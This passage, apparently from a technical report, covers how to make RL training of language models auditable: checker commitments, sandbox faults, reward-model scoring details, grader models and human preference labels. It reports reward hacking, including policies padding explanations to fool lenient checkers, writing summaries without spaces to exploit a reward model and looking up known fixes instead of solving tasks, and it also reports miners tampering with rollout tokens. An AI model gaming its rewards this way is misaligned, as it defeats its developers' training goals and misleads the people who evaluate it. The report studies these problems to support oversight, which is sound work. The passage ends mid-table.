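Nⱼ is the number of obligations in category *j*, eⱼ is the number that failed, and wⱼ is the category's weight. When the model writes both the code and the proof, postconditions (what must hold when the program finishes) have weight 1, and safety obligations, such as never reading past the end of a list, have weight 0.5. An attempt that proves three of four postconditions and both of two safety obligations scores (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.83. With equal weights, it would score 0.875.

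A complete proof adds a bonus of 2 to the score. Changing the specification subtracts 1 and forfeits the bonus, and telling the software to assume a claim instead of proving it subtracts 3. Ma and colleagues count the obligations before the episode starts, so the policy cannot raise its score by setting itself an easier list. They give programs that don't compile a score of 0, because no failed obligations are reported for them and the formula would otherwise give them a perfect 1.

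In the code-writing task, the score depends on a second, frozen neural network that rewrites the proof in every submission. The episode keeps the better of the two results. An auditor would need that network's weights as well as the proof checker to reproduce the score.

### What the developer has to fix

By the three-part test in the previous section, a checker usually needs six commitments:

| What the score depends on | How the score can change | What to commit to |
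|---|---|---|
| Checker code and version | A new version accepts 0.028672 for 448/15625 | The code and the libraries it uses |
| Reference answers or hidden tests | An extra test fails a program that used to pass | The answer key and every test |
| Container image (a packaged copy of the software the code runs in) | A library update breaks a working solution | A hash of the contents, since a label such as "latest" can point to a new image next week |
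| Time and memory limits | A slow but correct program fails | The limits and the type of machine |
| Partial-credit rules | Different weights turn 0.83 into 0.875 | The formula and its weights |
| Treatment of crashes | A crash counts as zero, triggers a retry or removes the rollout | The rule, and a log of every crash |

Resource limits can affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A time limit in seconds also makes the score depend on the hardware, because a program that needs nine seconds on one machine may exceed a ten-second limit on another. Counting processor steps instead of seconds would remove most of this dependence.

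The agent's access to files and the internet matters too. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, the model had looked up the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A policy could learn the same shortcut in training, and its reward would be as reproducible as one earned by working out the fix. The developer should therefore also commit to the network rules and the files the agent can read.

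### Broken tasks and discarded rollouts

In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that deals with many of these problems. They train a model inside a production coding agent on TMax-15K, a public collection of command-line tasks. Each task has a container definition, a test of its starting state and a hidden test of its final state. For every rollout, the system builds an isolated virtual machine (a sandbox) and runs the starting test. If that test fails, the system abandons the rollout and records the reason, because the fault is in the environment, not the policy. Otherwise the agent works until it finishes or runs out of turns or time. The system copies in the final test only after the agent stops, then runs it and deletes it, so the agent never sees it. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

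Before training, Li and colleagues ran the setup steps on all 14,601 task instances and marked 6.9% of them, about 1,000, as invalid. Most of these, 5.9% of all instances, failed their own starting test. If such a task stayed in the training run, every rollout would probably score 0 and the group would not affect the update.

Intermittent faults do more harm. Suppose that in the earlier group of eight rollouts, with two successes and six scores of 0, two of the six failed only because the sandbox crashed. If the crashes count as zeros, the update makes the policy less likely to produce text that may have been fine. If the developer drops them, the baseline rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and the advantage of each success falls from 0.75 to 0.67. Li and colleagues drop crashed rollouts and log a reason code.

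Dropping rollouts that fail because of infrastructure errors is sensible. But a dishonest developer can change what the policy learns, without falsifying any scores, by labeling unwelcome rollouts as infrastructure errors. The transcript should therefore include the discarded rollouts and the reasons for discarding them, so that the auditor can rerun some of them.

How easily the auditor can do this depends on where the test runs. In the command-line tasks, the final test inspects the machine that the agent has been changing, so the auditor needs a saved copy of that machine or must repeat the agent's commands. For software repairs, Li and colleagues extract the agent's code changes, apply them in a fresh sandbox and run the tests there, so the auditor needs only the changes, the image and the tests.

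Li and colleagues' training experiments compared two update rules inside this pipeline, so they don't measure how much the task checks improved the model.

### Recomputing rewards in a running system

Templar Research's *grail-v0* is a system for RL training in which outsiders, called miners, earn rewards for generating rollouts on their own hardware. A central trainer updates the model. In each cycle of about six minutes, other participants, called validators, check a sample of the previous cycle's rollouts. They confirm that each prompt is the one assigned to that miner, then compute the rollout's reward themselves and compare it with the miner's figure. Without the prompt check, a miner could answer an easier question and truthfully report the reward. An auditor could check prompts by deriving each one from the run's committed seed.

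Recomputing the reward didn't catch some miners who, early in the deployment, altered the first few tokens of a completion to insert the answer or a shortcut. An answer checker would pass such a rollout because the final answer is right, even though the policy didn't generate the altered tokens. Templar Research now also computes the probability of the reported tokens under the correct model, and looks especially at the least probable tenth. It acknowledges that some attacks are still possible.

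The trainer uses each batch while validators are still checking it, so a false rollout can affect the weights before anyone finds it. Templar Research reports that this did not destabilise its training. The effect stays in the weights, though, so the record should show auditors which rollouts later failed the check.

*grail-v0* protects the trainer from its contributors, but an auditor needs protection from the trainer. This is especially important when the trainer selects rollouts. The miners produce three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use, and the trainer keeps the groups that rank highest on a measure combining reward per token and the spread of advantages. This selection affects the weights, so a training proof would need a commitment to the ranking rule and a record of the rejected groups.

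### Flaky tests and replies that nobody can fetch again

Some tests give different results on identical code. The training method in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) works only if a task's environment behaves the same way every time. The researchers therefore ran each reference solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and test orders, and kept a task only if all three runs gave the same results. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, two collections of software tasks. Most of the tasks removed from SWE-Gym depended on the order in which a program happened to list its data, on randomised hashing or on time zones.

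Three runs reliably catch only the most inconsistent tests. A test that fails one time in ten gives the same result in all three runs 73% of the time. The filter also runs only the reference solution, but a policy's program may behave unpredictably where the reference doesn't.

Because some flakiness remains, one mismatch is not evidence of fraud. Suppose 0.5% of honestly scored rollouts would get a different score on a second run. If an auditor rescores 300 of them, the chance of at least one mismatch is 78%. To investigate a mismatch, the auditor can rescore the disputed rollout fifty more times. If the recorded score sometimes recurs, the test is flaky, but if it never does, the developer needs to explain the mismatch.

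A developer can remove some of the causes by starting the sandbox from a recorded random seed and setting its clock to a recorded time, so that the auditor can use the same values.

Many of the replies an agent gets, such as command output or a list of files, come from inside the sandbox. An auditor can recompute these replies by repeating the commands from the committed image, then compare them with the record. Replies from outside the sandbox can't reliably be recomputed. A web page may have changed since the run, an auditor can't rerun a search as of an earlier date, and repeating a payment request may move money again. The developer has to save these outside replies when they arrive, commit to them and obtain evidence of where they came from.

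That evidence is hard to get because ordinary web encryption authenticates messages with keys that both ends hold, so a developer could forge a page and a convincing record of receiving it. A service could sign its replies with a private key, but few do. Without such signatures, traffic between the sandbox and the internet would have to pass through a witness, such as a third-party relay that keeps a hash of everything it forwards.

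A saved reply is still enough to repeat the scoring. The rule-checking program in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* gives the same verdicts on a stored rollout as it gave live. It separates the user's words from text that tools returned. If a rule allows the agent to pay only people the user has named, a name on a web page doesn't count. The transcript therefore has to record the source of each piece of text, because a developer who relabelled a tool's reply as a message from the user could make the program accept a forbidden payment.

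The update should train the policy only on tokens it wrote, so the gradient also depends on the source of the text. Li and colleagues save the exact tokens the policy sampled and exclude any text they cannot trace to it. The resulting gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.076 with one computed on the full response, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Replaying a transcript that mixed up the sources could therefore produce quite different weights.

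### When a correct score rewards the wrong thing

An auditor may reproduce every score in a run and still misjudge what the policy learned. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, on tasks where a program can compute the true score. The tasks use access rules like those that decide whether an AI agent may send an email. Each set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and any earlier violations. The policy sees the decision and writes a short explanation. Since there are only 124,416 possible requests, the program can try them all and list every minimal set of features that would force the decision. The exact score is high when the explanation cites the features that mattered and few others.

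The researchers built seven degraded checkers and trained the same four-billion-weight model against each for 150 steps. The exact checker also scored every rollout but did not influence the training. The researchers measured each checker's selection error on sample explanations written for the purpose. Selection error is the chance that, given two explanations of different quality, the checker scores the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. In an audit before training, the outcome-only checker's selection error was 0.504. The figures below come from a second audit on the access rules used in training, which the researchers ran after these runs had finished. The model began with a true score of 0.731.

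| Checker used in training | What it scores | Selection error | True score after training (one figure per run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Citing the features that mattered and no others | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited features are enough to force the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Citing the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 0.193 | 0.692 |
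| Extraction noise | The exact score, after random errors about which features the text cites | 0.080 to 0.351 | 0.821 with 5% errors; 0.678, 0.648 with 15%; 0.641 with 30% |
| Coarse taxonomy | The exact score, but treating related features as one | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale policy | The exact score for a set of rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | The exact score, with a language model reading which features the text cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

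The policy learned to pad its explanations under the sufficiency and recall-only checkers. In one run with the sufficiency checker, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In one late example, the policy cited eight features, only three of which mattered, and the checker gave it 1.00 when its true score was 0.55. Under the outcome-only checker, nearly every rollout stated the right decision and scored 1, so the advantages were all zero and 137 of the 150 steps made no update. The stale-policy checker scored the policy too low, with averages of 0.619 and 0.458 at the end of its two runs, although the policy had improved about as much as under the exact checker. Training still worked because the checker mostly ranked the rollouts correctly, and an update based on differences from the group average depends mainly on the ranking.

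An auditor who reran the sufficiency checker would have got the same scores, including the 1.00. Even the checker with random errors is reproducible, because the researchers generated its errors from a fixed seed.

In the original runs, the harm was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps that made an update. The factor was 1.81 for checkers that overrated explanations and 0.77 for those that underrated them. In a second software implementation, the factors were 0.565 and 0.175. The sufficiency checker did harm in all ten repeat runs, in seven of them by more than two standard errors, but the loss was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers could not explain the difference. Their evidence that overrating does more damage is therefore fairly good, but the formula can't predict how much.

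Checkers for mathematics and code can be wrong, though Arunkumar and colleagues describe them as exact. The rule-based checker that rejected 52 correct answers was marking mathematics. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Rajan, which found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs, accept an incorrect fix.

An auditor can look for such faults without training anything. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewords a reference answer without changing its meaning and submits it to the checker. If the checker rejects the reworded answer, it has made an error, and no person needs to judge the case. If the checker accepts an answer after its meaning has been changed, it has made the opposite error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* compares a checker's verdicts with those of a stricter checker, although the stricter one also only approximates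 the truth.

All these tests require the checker's code and answer key, so the auditor could not run them if the developer had committed only to the scores. They also work best when someone can specify the right answer. For a task with no exact score, the auditor would have to write a stricter checker or read the developer's code and judge what it rewards.

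## Reward models and grader models

Developers often use a second neural network, either a reward model or a grader model, to score rollouts on qualities that a checker program can't judge, such as whether a summary reads well or a reply is tactful. An auditor can read a checker's code to see roughly what it rewards, but can't read a network's billions of weights that way and has to run it instead. Running it exactly as the developer did requires more than the weights.

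### How a reward model produces a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, which outputs one number instead of predicting the next token. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives the standard formula as

R(x, y) = W · h

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the list of numbers that the network computes at the token marking the end of the response, and W is a list of learned weights. Developers train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has picked the better one. The loss for a pair is

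L = −log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the preferred response and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. Because it depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero.

### What a hash of the weights leaves open

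A reward model computes a number at every token, but training uses only the one at the end marker. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. For a summary ending in "leave me alone?", the model output −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end marker, and only the 0.65 counts as the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested how well the earlier numbers predict which response is better. In seven ordinary reward models, the number at the end marker was higher for the better of two responses 84% to 94% of the time. The number halfway through was higher for the better response only 48% to 60% of the time, which is close to chance.

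The scoring software therefore has to find the right token. The software that Huang and colleagues describe finds the first padding token (filler that makes all the responses in a batch equally long) and takes the score from the token before it. Many programs also use the end marker as padding. In those programs, the same rule would pick the token before the end marker, and the summary would score 0.24.

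Some responses have no end marker because they reached the length limit. Huang and colleagues give these a fixed score of −1, whereas *VinePPO* (2024) cuts the response off and applies the reward to the last remaining token. When the reward scale has no natural zero, a fixed score can rank an unfinished response above a finished one. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a finished summary from the model before RL scored −3.42, lower than the −1 an unfinished summary would have received.

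The score also depends on the chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that separate the prompt from the response. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) uses three reward models, and each needs a different template. *Poolwise* (2026) tested how small mistakes in the template affect the drop in score when a response is paired with an unrelated prompt. For an 8-billion-weight model from Skywork, the score dropped by 3.16 points with the proper template and 0.51 without its end marker. Leaving out the start marker made no difference. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), changing the template changed 13% to 23% of five reward models' choices between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements. The paper's templates were far from the chat format of the models' training data, so a template mistake in an ordinary run might matter less.

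The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can change where the software reads the score. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) assigns a reward at the end of each sentence. A separate network finds the sentence boundaries, and extra code matches them to tokens, since a tokenizer may merge several spaces into one token. A developer who used this method would also have to commit to the sentence-splitting network.

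Other reward models output a number for every token and combine these numbers into one score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that estimate, at each token, the probability that the whole answer is correct. If the estimates were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their average would be 0.7 and their minimum 0.3, so the commitment should also include the combining rule.

Finally, the same reward model can give slightly different scores depending on how it is run. Huang and colleagues found that padding on the left instead of the right shifted the average score of their largest reward model by about 0.0005. Such a small shift seldom changes a ranking, but an auditor who expected identical numbers would see a mismatch on nearly every rollout. The developer should record the number format, software version and batch layout, and the auditor should allow a small tolerance.

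### From the model's output to the reward

Trainers often process the score before using it. Huang and colleagues subtract a constant from every score so that a set of human-written summaries averages zero. They store the constant in the reward model's last layer, so a hash taken before this step would not match the model that scored the run. PPO can also whiten the rewards, which means rescaling them by their spread across the batch. A response's reward then depends on the other responses in its batch.

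Length penalties can depend on the history of the run. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses

r̂ = r + (1 − len(y)/N) σ

where len(y) is the length of the response, N is the maximum length, and σ is here a moving average of how widely recent rewards have varied. With N set to 250, a response of length 125 gains half of σ. That is 0.5 points when σ is 1 and 1.5 points when σ is 3. To reproduce a score from the middle of the run, the auditor needs σ at that step. The developer can save it with each weight checkpoint, as it already does with the optimiser's running averages. The penalty in *AutoRule* (2025) has no such memory. It subtracts ½(len/300) − ½ from every score, so a response of length 600 always loses half a point.

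Clipping caps the reward. If the cap is 3, raw scores of 3.1 and 9 both become 3, and the update no longer favours the response that scored 9. For models that score each step of an answer, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two variants, capping each step's score and limiting how much the score changes from one step to the next. Another method in the survey scores each response relative to a reference response, which the developer would also have to commit to.

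Developers also combine several scorers. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 2 and 1. With equal weights, the first response wins 4 to 3, but if safety has three times the weight, the second wins 5 to 4.

Reward components don't have to be summed. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a search agent on a reward with five components. The policy learned to exploit the reward, so Verma gated it on correctness, so that a wrong answer can't earn much from the other components. Debugging the gated reward took five versions of the agent. An auditor who had the five scorers but not the formula that combined them could not tell whether the model had been trained with the gate.

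Some of these parts matter only for certain training methods. GRPO normalises the scores within each group, so a constant added to every score in the group, or a common divisor, cancels out.

| Part of the scoring rule | Example of its effect | Does it still matter under GRPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including the last layer | A retrained model ranks responses differently | Yes |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Without the end marker, the gap falls from 3.16 to 0.51 | Yes |
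| Position of the score | One token early gives 0.24 instead of 0.65 | Yes |
| Rule for unfinished responses | A fixed −1 beats a finished summary at −3.42 | Yes |
| Number format and batch layout | Padding on the other side shifts the average by 0.0005 | Rarely |
| Constant added to every score | Human-written summaries average zero | No, unless a cap or fixed score applies afterwards |
| Division by the batch's spread | The same response gets a different reward in another batch | No, with the same exception |
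| Clipping | 3.1 and 9 both become 3 | Yes |
| Length penalty | A response of length 600 loses half a point | Yes |
| Weights and formula for several scorers | The less safe response wins or loses | Yes |

### Proving a score without revealing the reward model

To rescore a rollout, the auditor needs the reward model. The developer may not want to share it, or may not have it because another company runs it and returns only the scores. Liao and colleagues designed VRMaaS for the second case. The company running the reward model sends each score with a package of evidence, called the artifact, that an auditor can check without seeing the full weights.

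The company runs the reward model in whole-number arithmetic and records the computation as a sequence of small tasks, such as multiplying two matrices or looking up an exponential in a table. It then proves that it did each task correctly. To check many matrix products together, the auditor's software in effect multiplies the error in each product by a random number and tests whether the results add up to zero. If any product is wrong, the total will almost certainly not be zero. A further step, called weight binding, shows that the weights used in these tasks are the ones the company committed to.

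The artifact ties the score to the committed weights, the rounding rules and lookup tables, the version of the checking software, and the order of the tasks. It also ties the score to one request, identified by a hash that covers a single-use random number and digests of the prompt and response.

Liao and colleagues compared this with a generic proof, which shows only that a computation produced the score. The generic proof caught false scores and tampered proof data. But it remained valid when they changed the request, model commitment, numerical configuration, version of the checking software or task order, or reused an old proof for a new request. In a training run, a developer could change the request to attach a good rollout's genuine score to a bad one, or change the model commitment to train with one reward model and report another.

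VRMaaS rejected all these substitutions. The comparison used two very small networks, and Liao and colleagues say a generic proof could be extended to cover the missing fields. On full-size models, VRMaaS rejected 13 attacks in each of three settings and accepted the honest artifact each time. To use VRMaaS for training, a developer would also need to include the step number and the rollout's position in the request, so that a score from one update could not be reused in another.

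The proof covers the whole-number version of the reward model. This version doesn't always agree with the original. Liao and colleagues tested Skywork reward models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 200 pairs of responses per setting, and counted how often both versions preferred the same response. The average difference between the two versions' scores is in brackets.

| Length in tokens | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
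|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 98% (0.15) | 99% (0.09) | 97.5% (0.11) |
| 256 | 97.5% (0.31) | 98% (0.23) | 97.5% (0.24) |
| 512 | 96.5% (0.57) | 97.5% (0.74) | 96% (0.94) |
| 1,024 | 93.5% (0.91) | 95% (1.73) | 94% (2.33) |

Agreement of 94% may be enough for a marketplace that pays for good answers, but it causes a problem for a training proof. If the trainer used the original scores and the proof covers the whole-number scores, an auditor would have to accept average errors of more than two points on long responses from the largest model. A dishonest developer could hide a lot of manipulation within that margin. Training on the whole-number scores from the start would avoid this, because the proof would cover the scores the trainer used, but it might make the reward model slightly worse. At 1,024 tokens, the original 8B model picked the response that a benchmark rates as better 87% of the time,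 compared with 83% for the whole-number version.

Making an artifact on a server with one A100 graphics processor took from 49.8 seconds for the 1B model at 256 tokens to 206.1 seconds for the 8B model at 512 tokens. Weight binding took 154.6 of the 206.1 seconds. Auditors needed 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check an artifact. Proving every score in a large run would take a lot of computation, but a developer who had already committed to the rollouts and scores could wait for the auditor to pick a sample and prove only the scores in it. Liao and colleagues completed only one to five runs per setting, so the timings are approximate.

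The proof also doesn't cover tokenization or the embedding lookup. It starts from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the network, and it doesn't prove which position holds the last token. The artifact contains a digest of the response, but nothing proves that the embeddings came from that response. A dishonest provider could run the reward model correctly on a better response and attach the score to a worse one. To prevent this, the proof would have to include the lookup, or the auditor would have to repeat it on the committed text and confirm that the proof started from the resulting embeddings.

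If the developer is willing to put the reward model in a trusted cluster, none of this is necessary. The cluster can rerun the model, starting from the text, and compare the scores.

### Grader models

A grader model's scores depend on both its weights and its instructions, so a commitment to a grader has to include the full text of its instructions and rubric, with any example answers. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), models judging computer-use agents became stricter about what counted as success when their instructions told them to look for redundant steps and find the first error. *Libra* (2025) compared two templates for scoring a single response, and its own template gave better accuracy for most of the models tested. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) averages over four differently worded versions of the same instruction to reduce the effect of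 wording, so a developer using this method would have to commit to all four.

Graders usually write their verdict as text, sampling each token at random, so the same grader can give the same response different marks. If a grader gives a response a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 3 with probability 0.2, two independent gradings will disagree 32% of the time, and an auditor can't distinguish a false score from random variation on a single rollout. The developer can prevent this by committing in advance to the temperature and random seed for each grading. Committing to the seed also stops the developer from grading a response ten times and keeping the mark it prefers.

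Another approach uses the probabilities themselves. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) has the grader write a critique followed by a whole-number mark, then calculates the average mark from the probability the model gave each option. In the example above, that is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8. The calculation involves no random draw, but it depends on the critique, which the model may have sampled. If the transcript includes the critique, an auditor with the model can feed it back in and recompute the 3.8 without generating any text. The code that extracts the mark and the rule for replies that contain no mark also need commitments.

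All of this assumes that the auditor can run the grader. Many developers use graders that another company hosts and offers only through an API, so they have no weights to hash. The model's name is a poor substitute for a hash because the company can change the model behind the name or withdraw it before the audit.

The company may also alter the input. Google's Gemini API always applies a chat template, according to *TOPReward* (2026), which uses models to score robots' progress on tasks. In the paper's test on one set of robot videos, adding a template to an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, lowered a measure of how well the scores followed the robot's progress from 0.947 to 0.269.

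A score from an API is therefore attested, like a reply from a live website. The developer can save the request and the reply, but the auditor needs evidence that the reply came from the company. The company could sign each reply along with an identifier for the exact model version, or keep old versions available to auditors for some years. Liao and colleagues suggest that their kind of artifact could also cover scores from language-model graders, although the proof would have to be adapted to how those models produce a score. If none of these options is available, a developer who expects an audit should use a grader with downloadable weights and keep a copy.

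### Reward models that change during a run

A policy trained for long enough against a fixed reward model tends to exploit the model's errors. Two of Huang and colleagues' smallest policies earned higher rewards than their other policies by writing summaries without spaces between words. GPT-3.5, used as an outside judge, preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One remedy is to collect new judgements on the policy's recent rollouts and retrain the reward model on them.

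Every retrained version of a reward or grader model needs its own commitment, and the transcript has to state the update at which that version took over. Liao and colleagues' scheme already gives each new checkpoint a new identifier, so old scores stay checkable against the version that produced them. Stating the update may not be enough when rollouts wait in a queue, because a rollout scored by version 1 might enter an update after version 2 has taken over. The transcript should therefore name the version beside each score. If the length penalty uses a running average, the transcript should also state whether the average carried over or started again.

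As at the start of the run, the developer must commit to each version before generating any rollouts that version will score, and must sample those rollouts with a random number drawn after the commitment. Otherwise the developer could fit version 2 to rollouts already generated. Retraining after every update would require a new commitment and random number for each version, which may be slow if the numbers come from a public service that publishes them at fixed intervals.

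### Whether the proof must cover the reward model's training

If the developer commits to the reward model's weights and the rest of the scoring rule, an auditor can reproduce every score in the run. It is less clear whether the auditor also needs a proof of how the developer trained the reward model.

A proof can arguably stop at the reward model's weights, without covering how they were trained, because the reward model affects the policy only through its scores. Two reward models with the same weights but different histories would have trained the same policy. The policy's own starting point, however, needs a chain of proofs reaching back to its first training, because traces of its earlier training survive in the final weights.

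The auditor can also test the reward model directly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten public reward models by ranking single tokens by the scores they received as responses. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. An auditor of a training run has an easier search, because the only reward-model inputs that affected the policy are the rollouts in the transcript.

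Knowing the training data would not replace such tests, because an auditor could not work out a reward model's scores from the data alone. Huang and colleagues trained each size of reward model four times on the same data with different random seeds. For the middle size, accuracy varied by only about 0.003, but the average score varied by about 2.4 points, more than the spread of scores within a typical model.

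Nikulkov started from public models that Alibaba and Meta had released, so a proof that also covered how those models were trained would require records that only those companies have. Any developer who downloads a finished reward model would likewise need records that only its original developer has.

The main counterargument is that reproducing a score doesn't explain it. Suppose a reward model slightly favours responses that flatter the user, adding 0.1 to some scores, which is too little to stand out in any one of them. An auditor might find this preference by comparing thousands of rollouts, but only after thinking to look for flattery. The training data might show it at once, for instance if it includes instructions for the human judges to prefer a warm tone.

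Some rules also restrict training data rather than behaviour. If a regulator forbids training on a certain dataset, a developer could train the reward model on it and let the scores pass its influence to the policy. A proof that checks the reward model's weights but not how they were trained would miss this.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a developer trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, so an ordinary training proof would include those pairs as training data. If proofs stopped at the reward model's weights, a developer could keep the same pairs out of the audit by training a reward model on them first.

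The three-part test settles part of the disagreement. An auditor can tell from the scoring rule and the rollouts whether the run rewarded a particular behaviour, but also needs the reward model's training to tell which data influenced the model.

The second audit is not very demanding, at least for a reward model that the developer trained before the run. The 2023 schemes apply to this training because it uses a fixed dataset, and so does their defence of making the order of the data depend on its hash. The training is also short. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models for one pass through 92,858 pairs, or about 1,450 steps, and their policies on a million rollouts. They started the reward model and the policy from the same kind of fine-tuned model. Where both start from the same model, one chain of proofs covers their earlier training.

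It would be reasonable to require the developer to commit to the reward model's training record when it commits to the weights, and to prove that training only if an auditor asks. The added commitment takes almost no extra work. Retrained versions need the same treatment, and the rollouts they learned from are already in the transcript. For a downloaded reward model, the developer can commit only to the weights and to where it got them. Even a complete proof of the reward model's training has to take the preference labels as given, because no auditor can recompute them.

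## Human preference labels

An auditor can trace a policy's rewards to the reward model, and the reward model to its training data. For many reward models, that data includes human preference labels, which nobody can recompute, so the auditor needs other evidence that the labels are genuine.

### From a label to an update

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the usual procedure. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the policy on the reward model's scores, using prompts without human labels. One contractor's ranking of nine responses could supply 36 pairwise comparisons for training.

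The reward model turns choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and equals σ(d), with the same σ as in the reward model's loss. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.1 gives 75%. Fitting the model means finding weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which leads to that loss, −log σ(d).

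A label that contradicts a reward model's ranking of two responses changes their scores more than a label that agrees with it. Suppose the model scores one response 1.1 higher than the other, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75 that a labeller prefers it. A label that favours the higher-scoring response widens the gap with a gradient of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and a label that favours the other response narrows it with a gradient of 0.75. The gradients balance when 75% of the labels favour the higher-scoring response. If somebody flips 10% of the labels on such pairs, only 70% favour it, and the gap shrinks to 0.85.

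Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO needs no reward model, because the policy can supply the score itself, as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for a response and the reference policy's. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π₀(y_l)] )

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other one, π is the policy and π₀ is the fixed reference policy, which the developer must also commit to. At the start π usually equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that a person prefers y_w is 50%. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes y_w 150 times more probable and y_l 400 times less probable. The logarithms are then about 5 and −6, the gap is 1.1 and the implied chance is 75%.

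An auditor has less to check in a DPO run, because the dataset exists before training starts and there are no scores or baselines. Replaying a training step would also show if the developer had trained on the opposite of a recorded choice, because that pair would push the weights the other way and the replayed step wouldn't match. But replay cannot show that a person made the recorded choice.

### Why nobody can recompute a label

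People do not always choose the same answer when they compare a pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%.

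Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found inconsistent ratings in two public datasets of human ratings. One person rated an AI's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in wording. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

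People often disagree with one another too. The InstructGPT paper reports agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and among a separate group that OpenAI hired without a screening test. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement on 300 sampled pairs, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports it on 5,651 pairs, each compared by three experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair and could call it a tie.

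| Source | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labellers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Separate, unscreened labellers | 77.3% |
| *TaP* | Human annotators | Nearly 80% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Two experts from a pool of 16 | 71.4% |
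| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | All three experts on a pair | 57.8% |
| Jha | Two experts, with ties allowed | 49.9% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person three days later | 68.0% |

Jha's figure is lower partly because a tie from one person and a win from the other count as a disagreement. The other figures suggest that two people choosing between two responses agree about 70% to 80% of the time, and the rate has not clearly risen since 2022. Agreement also depends on the subject, and in the study with three experts it was highest for law and lowest for the arts.

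Labellers also disagree for reasons other than noise. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and the experts picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. So when an auditor's new labellers disagree with the recorded labels, the reason may only be that they are a different kind of labeller.

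### What a label record can fix

Although the auditor can't repeat the judgement, the developer can record everything around it. Each part of the record closes off one way of misusing a label:

| Part of the record | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|
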